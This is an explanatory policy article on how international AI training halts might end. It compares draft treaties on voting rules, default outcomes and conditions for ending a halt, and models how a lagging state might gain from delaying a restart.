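# Why states behind in AI might prolong an international training halt

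## What is an international AI training halt, and who would have to agree to end it?

An international AI training halt is an agreement between governments to stop, or to cap, the training of the most capable AI systems until the parties lift the limit. No government has joined one. The existing drafts come from researchers and campaigners who think unrestricted AI development could end in catastrophe and want more time for safety research. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most of the proposed agreements are meant to end eventually, because a permanent ban would also give up the benefits of better AI. Finke adds that the ending has received little attention because early work concentrated on the restrictions.

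Suppose two states have stopped training AI under an agreement that requires the consent of both to restart. When the halt began, one state, the leader, had the most capable systems, and the other, the laggard, was some months behind. Two years later, a panel of scientists appointed by both governments reports that the safety work they had agreed to wait for is complete. The leader proposes to restart, but the laggard refuses, so training stays stopped.

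The refusal may be sincere, since whether a technology has become safe enough is a matter of judgement. But the laggard may also want more time because it has used the two years to narrow the gap, or it may expect the leader to offer chips or know-how in exchange for its consent. Economists call this last tactic hold-up. A government with any of these motives would say publicly that the safety work needs more time, so the leader would have trouble telling which motive it had. Finke notes that some actor might spend resources on keeping an agreement in force after safe development had become possible, but raises this as a design concern, without a model or historical case to support it. Since no halt exists, the evidence has to come from draft agreements, formal models, the conduct of states and the record of older treaties.

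### What a halt would limit

Developers train a modern AI model by running it over enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. Frontier training, meaning training at or beyond the level of the best existing systems, takes many thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. The amount of computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days without interruption to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

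This is why drafters tend to write limits in FLOP. A model's capabilities become clear only after training, and experts disagree about the tests. Inspectors can count chips beforehand, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The European Union's AI Act already uses a FLOP threshold, though not to halt training. If a general-purpose model's training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer.

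A cap on computation slows AI without stopping it. Finke, who assumes such a cap, expects progress to continue even if the limit is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation. A freeze on all capability research would try to prevent this by also forbidding work on algorithms. It would be much harder to check, since a small team with a new idea is harder to detect than a data centre.

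An international halt differs from a company's pause or a national moratorium because a rival government has a say in the restart. A company can end its own pause whenever its managers choose, and a country can likewise end its own moratorium. In November 2026, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. If Congress passed such a law, it could also repeal it.

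### Whose consent a restart would need

International bodies may decide by unanimity, consensus or qualified majority. Under unanimity, every member must vote in favour. Under consensus, the chair asks for objections and declares the decision adopted if there are none, so a reluctant government can let a proposal pass by staying silent. A laggard that wanted delay could withhold its yes vote under unanimity, but would have to object openly under consensus. Both procedures can be called consensus rules, because a decision fails if any one entitled member objects. A qualified majority rule sets a threshold above half. The Council of the European Union, for example, passes most laws with the votes of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the Union's population.

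The choice of voting rule matters more as the number of parties grows. Finke's scenario has 33 signatories, the NATO members and China. If a restart required a two-thirds majority, 22 states could approve it and 12 could block it. Under a consensus rule, any one state could block it, and 32 of the 33 would be behind the leader in AI to some degree. The parties could reduce the number of vetoes by reserving the decision for a few members, much as the UN Charter gives a veto to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

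If decisions require unanimity, the effect of a single objection depends on the default outcome, meaning what stays in force when the parties decide nothing. If the halt has no end date, the parties vote on whether to lift it, and one objection keeps it in place. If it expires after five years unless renewed, they vote on whether to extend it, and one objection lets training resume. Most drafts make the halt the default, which favours parties that want delay.

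If a halt treaty had no clause on how it ends, general treaty law would give it unlimited duration and require all the parties to consent to ending it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, lets a treaty end either as its own provisions specify or at any time by consent of all the parties. (The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.) A single state would also find it difficult to leave. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 offers a narrow way out after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke's example is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the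 signatories have.

Finke also distinguishes relaxing a halt from ending it. The parties could raise the FLOP limit in steps, and a high enough limit would have the same effect as none. Raising it gradually seems to soften the all-or-nothing vote in the two-state case, but under a consensus rule everyone must agree to each step, so a laggard would have several chances to object instead of one.

The value of a veto also depends on what physically stops the leader from training. Under some proposals, signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any one of them could stop the others by withholding its key. A laggard's refusal to end the halt would then keep the leader's machines from running. Finke assumes the less favourable case, in which no such mechanism exists and great powers comply mainly to protect their reputation. The veto then binds the leader only as long as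 the leader prefers complying to breaking the agreement or withdrawing from it.

### Who leads, and by how much

The United States leads in AI, and China is its nearest competitor. Finke assumes that American models are around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 months behind closed ones. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, but this figure is only indirect evidence of China's lag because it compares models by how they are released, not by country.

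Analysts generally estimate a lead in months by counting the time between the leader's model reaching a level of performance and a rival's model matching it. This count covers only systems that outsiders can test, and the leader may have much stronger ones in its laboratories when a halt begins. It also measures how long catching up took while both sides were training freely. Catching up during a halt, with the laggard's training under the same cap and the leader not advancing, could take more or less time.

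Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, put the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and found that the two countries' models had traded the lead since early 2025, as reported in *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an article by Vietnam's state radio, VOV. That gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. The article also reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, ten times as many as any other country.

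The gap may be even wider in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 processors Washington lets them buy, because they were trying to build their own chip supply, in which they were "probably many years behind". His remark appears in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump claimed in September that the United States led in AI by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He offered no measurement and made the claim while explaining why he would not share American technology.

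These numbers determine how much a state could gain by delaying the end of a halt. A state 4 to 7 months behind in models might hope to catch up in the time diplomats routinely spend on a disputed clause. If it is also years behind in chips, it could catch up under the cap but fall behind again once the cap was lifted, which would give it a reason to keep refusing to end the halt. Its government's beliefs about the gap may matter more than the gap's actual size. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States has the advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

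### Where diplomacy stands

The talks under way in late 2026 concern something much smaller than a halt. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, with the next exchange by November 2026. The Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange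 in November. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Expectations for the November round were modest. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

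Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included the point, according to VOA, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. News coverage of the summit describes talks between the presidents but mentions no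 separate session of the new dialogue.

The United States and China kept competing that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

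China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, while talks with Washington continued alongside, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Days earlier, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column in India's Tribune, the signatories asked that companies publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and that governments report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability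 thresholds.

As the column describes them, none of these requests amounts to a halt, though a body that convenes states at a threshold could become the place where they negotiate one. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. India has long argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap between states, and the call raises a similar concern. This complicates the two-state case, because a state that expects a halt to keep it behind has a reason to vote for the restart.

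## What do existing proposals say about ending a halt?

The existing proposals differ in whose refusal would keep the limits in place.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, so the draft is closer to a freeze on AI capabilities than to a simple cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues think the halt might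 have to last decades, and they list the loss of the American lead in AI as one of its drawbacks.

### Two vetoes in the MIRI draft

Article III creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Council decisions require consensus. Below the Council, the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of experts under a Director-General, tracks chips and proposes changes to the FLOP limits. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

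If the technical body concluded that the limit could safely rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the Director-General would propose the change, and either Washington or Beijing could veto it. Resuming work on superintelligence would require amending the agreement, because Article I forbids the parties to develop it. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect only by consensus of the Council. On the most natural reading, a state behind in AI could let a higher FLOP limit through by staying silent but would have to agree openly to an amendment.

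Emergency changes have the opposite default. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A laggard could therefore veto changes to the existing limits indefinitely, but a stricter emergency limit would need the leader's consent to last beyond thirty days.

The vetoes also cover individual training runs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP stay legal, but American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve each run in writing, and either side may refuse. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower figure in around a week. A laggard that hoped to catch up under the cap would therefore need American approval for almost every serious run, and could use only methods on an approved list. If the laggard refused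 to end the halt, the leader could respond by withholding approvals. That leaves the laggard in a weaker position than in the simple two-state case, where only the laggard had something to withhold.

Other parties have no vote on these decisions. Under Article XIV they may send the Council recommendations, which it need not adopt. The Council must also invite all parties to a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the limits. India or France, for example, could neither prolong the halt nor end it, and their developers would need both inspectors' signatures for a run above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent. They expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and leave the choice of members to negotiation. Because the Council decides by consensus, each new member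 would gain a veto, which would give states a reason to bargain for a seat.

Scher and colleagues defend the high bar for amendments because it makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". They worry about a government that grows impatient and wants to race. Their notes on Article XIV also mention overzealous officials who might impose needless restrictions. They do not discuss a Council member that refuses to loosen the limits because it benefits from the delay. The consensus rule protects that member just as effectively as it protects a cautious one.

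Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A party can withdraw with twelve months' notice if it gives up its large chip clusters, but the halt continues for everyone else. If the two Council members cannot agree on a change, the limits stay as they are.

### The conditions for lifting it

Scher and colleagues describe what should change before the halt ends, but in the body of the paper, not in the articles on revision and duration. The conditions "may include" several years of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), wide expert agreement that alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might want to add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability.

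It would be hard to show that some of the proposed conditions for ending a halt had been met. A state that was behind and wanted more time could claim, sincerely or not, that superintelligence would still destabilise relations between states, and the leading state would have no test to disprove it.

Scher and colleagues favor a long halt because, they argue, nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they would rather prepare for decades and let leaders end the halt sooner if they come to think that is safe. Ending it early would require both Council members to change their minds, so the halt would continue if the leading state alone came to believe that a shorter one was enough.

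An appendix to Scher and colleagues' paper sketches six stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two governments and reaching the full agreement at stage four. In stage five the parties use the time to solve alignment and the social problems of advanced AI, and in stage six the world builds superintelligence safely. The appendix has no step for deciding that stage five is over. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, so they may simply not have reached the question.

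### A majority rule in a related draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Much of its wording matches that of the MIRI paper, including the FLOP limits and the unlimited duration, but the voting rules are very different. The Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

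A majority of this Council can change the FLOP limits. Members first seek consensus, then vote if they haven't reached it after 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the limits. At full attendance, a member that is behind in AI would need seven others to vote with it to block an increase.

Amending the main text is harder. Either every party must accept the amendment, or the Council must recommend it and no party reject it within 90 days. One small state could therefore block an amendment, though it could not stop the Council from raising the limit. If a high enough limit amounts to no limit, as Finke argues, a majority could undo much of the halt without an amendment. It is unclear how far a majority could go, because a change to the purpose of an article counts as an amendment.

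People with ties to the same institute wrote two drafts with nearly opposite answers to the question of who can block a restart. Scher and colleagues gave China and the United States a veto because they judge that no agreement would work without both countries, and that the rules should reflect their power. Limiting AI training does not technically require either veto. The other draft's majority rule prevents a lagging state from blocking a restart alone, but it also lets other states outvote the United States on a technology in which it leads. The draft states that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, and neither text has been through a negotiation in which a government might object.

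### Finke's expiry date

The record of real treaties offers little help in choosing criteria. Finke examined the clauses on ending in eight treaty regimes:

- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, together with its Montreal Protocol
- the START agreements, which limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arms
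- the Paris Agreement on climate change
- the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright

None of the existing proposals includes criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most of the clauses deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal has been reached. Several treaties have a fixed term instead. START ran for fifteen years, with five-year extensions by agreement. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, any one signatory could end the whole arrangement after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, without the others' consent.

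Finke therefore builds criteria from scratch and judges them by four standards. A condition is accurate if it is met when, and only when, the risks have fallen. It is verifiable if the parties can tell without dispute whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used something like it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking rests on the assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A laggard that joined mainly to slow its rival would rank the standards differently.

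The grades are Finke's own qualitative judgements:

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition for loosening | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
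| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Criteria written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI. It is the only type graded high for accuracy, and Finke says that how to measure it is still an open problem. The articles of the MIRI draft belong under "No condition for loosening" because they make ending the halt depend on the Council's consent. Finke objects that such agreements might continue after the risks have been dealt with.

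Finke asks that a condition for ending the halt stay accurate even when someone is trying to manipulate it, because some actor might work to keep the agreement in force. Scher and colleagues list a global AI project among their conditions. Finke notes that if the project had to include a particular country before the halt could end, "that state would have considerable influence over keeping the agreement in force". China would be an obvious candidate, because the race would continue if the project excluded it. Finke offers no case in which a state has used such a position.

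Finke recommends that a halt agreement end after five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose criteria for loosening the limits and determine whether those criteria have been met. If the parties cannot agree on the criteria by the end of the fifth year, they could agree to extend the halt by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research and wrote binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. An AI agreement would instead set the limits first and the rules for lifting them later.

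As with any halt that expires unless renewed, a laggard could not prolong this one alone. Even if it rejected every set of criteria to gain time, it would need the leader's consent to an extension. But the same rule would let a reckless leader end the halt by declining to extend it while the safety problems were still unsolved. Finke also expects developers who foresee the expiry to spend the last years preparing for a larger push, and interested parties to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote.

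Finke's proposal still leaves room to delay the end of a halt. Finke wants the parties rather than the new organisation to have the final word on the criteria, because governments differ in how much they fear AI and an organisation acting alone might make the criteria too lax or too strict. A laggard could hold out for a demanding standard during those negotiations, and the leader might accept one if it also feared an uncontrolled restart. Finke does not specify whether the limits would remain in force between the adoption of the criteria and the finding that they have been met. If they would, a strict standard could prolong the halt well beyond five years. To guard against deadlock, Finke suggests letting a designated group of signatories approve the next phase, which would reduce the number of vetoes but not eliminate them.

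### Plan A's joint ceiling

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presented the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and estimated that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research. The plan's own phrase "verified slowdown", quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is more accurate, because AI keeps improving for years before the pause begins.

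Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing chips to data centres that both can audit. They cap AI capability and, from the early 2030s, raise the cap together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most gifted humans and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once humans trust the AIs enough, they hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which is final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of day-to-day policy.

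Alexander does not say who would decide when to hand control to the AIs. He writes that "we" do so once "we're very certain" that they are aligned, and a forum post, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, also uses "we". Neither account mentions a council, a vote or a test. The two governments raise the ceiling together, which probably means that either could block an increase. Alexander calls other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

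After the handover, the timing of superintelligence no longer depends on governments' consent. In the scenario, the AIs start working on it soon after the handover and reach it in 2040, but Alexander adds that humans should give them until 2100 if they ask for it. A state that wanted something in return for its consent would have to ask before the handover. It could ask each time the ceiling rises and again at the end of the pause.

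Another year of waiting would also hurt the leader less under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, so a laggard could demand less in return for ending the halt. Under the MIRI draft, the world goes without new frontier systems for the length of the halt, while the systems paused under Plan A already cure diseases and produce yearly growth in double or even triple digits. However, countries with equal AI may still grow at different rates. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, which would make the American economy about nine times larger relative to China's after a decade. In the plan, the two governments confine such growth to zones that both can monitor. Without that provision, a laggard could lose ground during the pause and might want it to end.

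### The dispute over an exit plan

In his case for Plan A, Alexander argues against halts with no schedule. He notes that agreements break down over time. The START treaties lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also cites an estimate that a state could hide about 1.5% of its chips and would need somewhat more than a decade to produce AI with a decisive military advantage on them. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous training possible on hardware too small for inspectors to find. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two, before it fails.

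Supporters of a longer shutdown dispute this. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, some people preferred what the scenario calls Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. One commenter thought the project had rejected Plan S because it did not see what people would do with the extra time, and suggested using the time to enhance human intelligence. An author replied that raising intelligence across the population was almost impossible within thirty years. Another reply from the project conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". These are informal exchanges between people who all want to slow AI, and they concern long shutdowns in general, not the text of the MIRI draft.

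The criticism is partly fair to that draft. The draft suggests conditions for ending the halt, gives a body the power to end it and sets aside a stage for solving the problems, which is more of an exit plan than most treaties contain. But it doesn't tie the decision to the conditions, so neither Council member would be obliged to agree to end the halt even if every condition were met. Finke reports that some people see the lack of consensus on how a halt should end as an obstacle to agreeing to one at all.

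If Alexander is right about decay, a state that is behind would also have a reason to limit its delay. If the agreement collapsed before the state caught up, it would be back in a race it was losing. Such a state would want to hold out long enough to close the gap and then settle.

| Proposal | Who must consent to loosen or end the halt | Default outcome | Stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, each with a veto. Other parties may only recommend. | The halt continues without a time limit. | Suggested in the body of the paper, with no binding test for ending the halt |
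| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A majority of a fifteen-member Council for the FLOP limits. Any one party can block an amendment. | The halt continues without a time limit. | None in the articles on revision and duration |
| Finke | The signatories, or a designated group of them, to adopt criteria or extend the halt | The halt ends after five years. | A new organisation proposes them. They must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. |
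| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | Apparently the United States and China together, with no named body for the handover | The ceiling apparently stays where it is. | Near-certainty that the AIs are aligned |

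## Does a halt help a state that is behind?

All four proposals give a state that is behind some ability to delay a restart, but it would have a reason to do so only if time under the halt improved its position. That depends on what the halt covers and how well it is enforced. If the limit is above the lagging state's current level, that state can keep training legally while the leader waits. If inspectors enforce a freeze on all capability work by both sides, the gap stays the same. If ideas, staff, published models or chips still reach the lagging state during the freeze, the gap narrows even though nobody is openly training better systems.

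### A cap above the laggard's level

Suppose the leader's largest training run used 10²⁷ FLOP and the laggard's largest used 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep the leader's runs at their present size but allow the laggard runs ten times larger than its largest so far. With enough chips and time, the laggard could catch up without secrecy. A ceiling on capability, like the one in Plan A, would have the same effect if the leader had reached it and the laggard had not.

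A low cap, by contrast, is close to a freeze for a laggard. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which Chinese developers have already passed. Neither side could train anything larger, but the leader would keep the models it had trained before the halt, unless the agreement required it to give them up. To match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the laggard would need methods a thousand times more efficient. That would take ten years if efficiency doubled every year, and the draft also restricts research into such methods.

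### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

A state six months behind in AI could take a year to catch up after the leader stops, twice as long as it might expect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, explains why by modeling a leader and a follower during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at the end.

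The follower advances by an amount *a* each month through its own research. It also gains a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its total monthly progress is therefore *a* + δ*G*.

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks by that amount every month. Own research keeps contributing the same quantity, but diffusion contributes less and less, because there is less left to learn from the leader. The gap reaches zero after

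*T\** = (1/δ) ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = δ*G*/*a*.

*T\** is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm and *G* is the gap when the leader stops. *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at that moment. The larger *u* is, the more the follower slows down as it approaches the leader.

Suppose the gap is measured in months of the follower's earlier progress, and the follower starts six units behind. It has been moving at one unit a month, with about 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, so *u* is about 3.9. In the first six months it covers about 4.1 units. By then its speed has fallen to about 0.45 units a month, and the last 1.9 units take another six months, for a total of about twelve. If the same two-to-one ratio applied to published estimates of China's lag, which range from four to seven months, China would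 need eight to fourteen months to catch up with a stopped leader.

Gan assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and calculates what share of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for both to be true. The share is about 80% in the simple version above and 81% in a fuller version, where computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. If the catch-up time stayed at twelve months, the simple version would require 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario and says they are not estimates of what any country can do.

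*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. It estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American work. Following the leader therefore shortens their lag by about seven months. This rough figure measures something different from Gan's diffusion share, but both suggest that a laggard with fewer chips gets much of its speed from the leader.

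This dependence also makes it hard for a follower to stay level. Gan considers a follower that advances throughout a 36-month halt while the leader waits. It passes the leader's stopped systems, but then it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The leader still reaches the end of the scale first, at month 39.6, less than four months after it restarts. A state that caught up in models but not in chips would soon be behind again, unless it could use its temporary lead before the restart, a possibility Gan allows for.

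### A freeze that holds

The twelve-month figure is for a follower working at full speed while the leader stands still, so it applies to a pause by the leader alone or a cap that only the leader has reached. If both sides obey a freeze, the gap *G* stays the same however long the freeze lasts, because Gan counts a country as complying only if it stops its own capability research and stops adopting anything that would raise its capability.

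A halt does shorten the time the laggard would need to catch up if it broke the freeze, because chips keep accumulating during it. In Gan's example, each side has sixteen times as much computing power after two years. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme would start with its own research running four times as fast. In the formula, a larger *a* makes *u* smaller and the catch-up time shorter. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. If the agreement also stopped the growth of computing power, the catch-up time would not shrink as the halt went on.

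Gan repeats the calculation for followers that start just as far behind but rely less on the leader, as a country with more chips of its own would.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of freeze | After 24 months of freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
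| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| 0% (same computing power as the leader) | 100% | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

A shorter catch-up time makes a breach of the freeze more dangerous to the leader, and Gan uses catch-up time to work out how long an agreement could survive. A shorter catch-up time helps a state that is behind much less if it intends to comply. Waiting doesn't improve its models, and any gain from its growing stock of chips comes only after the freeze ends, when the leader will have more chips too.

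States often resist a freeze that they expect to keep them in second place. Pakistan has for years blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, on the ground that India has the larger stockpile. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues in a commentary that a truce makes more sense the smaller the gap between two powers, because cooperation then preserves the existing balance of power. A state far behind should therefore have more reason to refuse a freeze than a near-equal, because it would be agreeing to a larger imbalance.

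But a state that is behind also has to consider where it would stand if the race continued. In Gan's example, a leader at full speed takes about fifteen months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only about three to cover the second, because better AI speeds up research. A follower still six months behind when the leader finished would be less than halfway up the scale, where the leader had been at month twelve. The same lag in months would have become a much larger gap in capability. A government that believed this would prefer to freeze the gap early, while it was small. One that expected steady progress, or thought its rival was about to run into limits, would have little reason to.

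### A halt that leaks

A freeze strict enough to stop everything passing from the leader to the laggard would be difficult to enforce. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy, and lists several ways in which they benefit. They train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. They also use efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and train on the same specialised data and practice environments at lower cost. Spies may steal methods or model weights, and researchers can read blog posts or hear about promising techniques at parties. Smugglers also bring chips into China.

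A halt on training would stop few of these directly. Published model weights cannot be recalled, and engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them. Suppose diffusion continued at the rate in Gan's example, about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, and the laggard did no research of its own. The gap would shrink by 72% in one year and 92% in two, but never quite close. These figures are upper bounds, because developers absorb most of what they learn from a rival by training new models, which a halt would forbid. They could still collect the ideas and use them once the halt ended.

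ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and similar methods. If those methods are worth six months of progress to China, and American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Each step up in capability also takes several times more computation than the last, so a laboratory that gave up a large share of its computing power would lose less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead.

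That conclusion concerns a slowdown by one country while China continues, so it does not settle what would happen under a halt that binds both. It does agree with Gan's formula that the laggard gains fastest early on, because a leader that has stopped leaves less and less to learn from. In the six-month example, the follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the twelve months.

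### What the laggard gives up by waiting

A halt also deprives the laggard of the benefits of better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His forecasts are for the world in general, and he does not estimate what a particular country would lose by waiting. A laggard could still use existing models in its factories and hospitals during a halt. But if the rules kept it from adopting the leader's methods, its models would remain weaker than the leader's for as long as the halt lasted.

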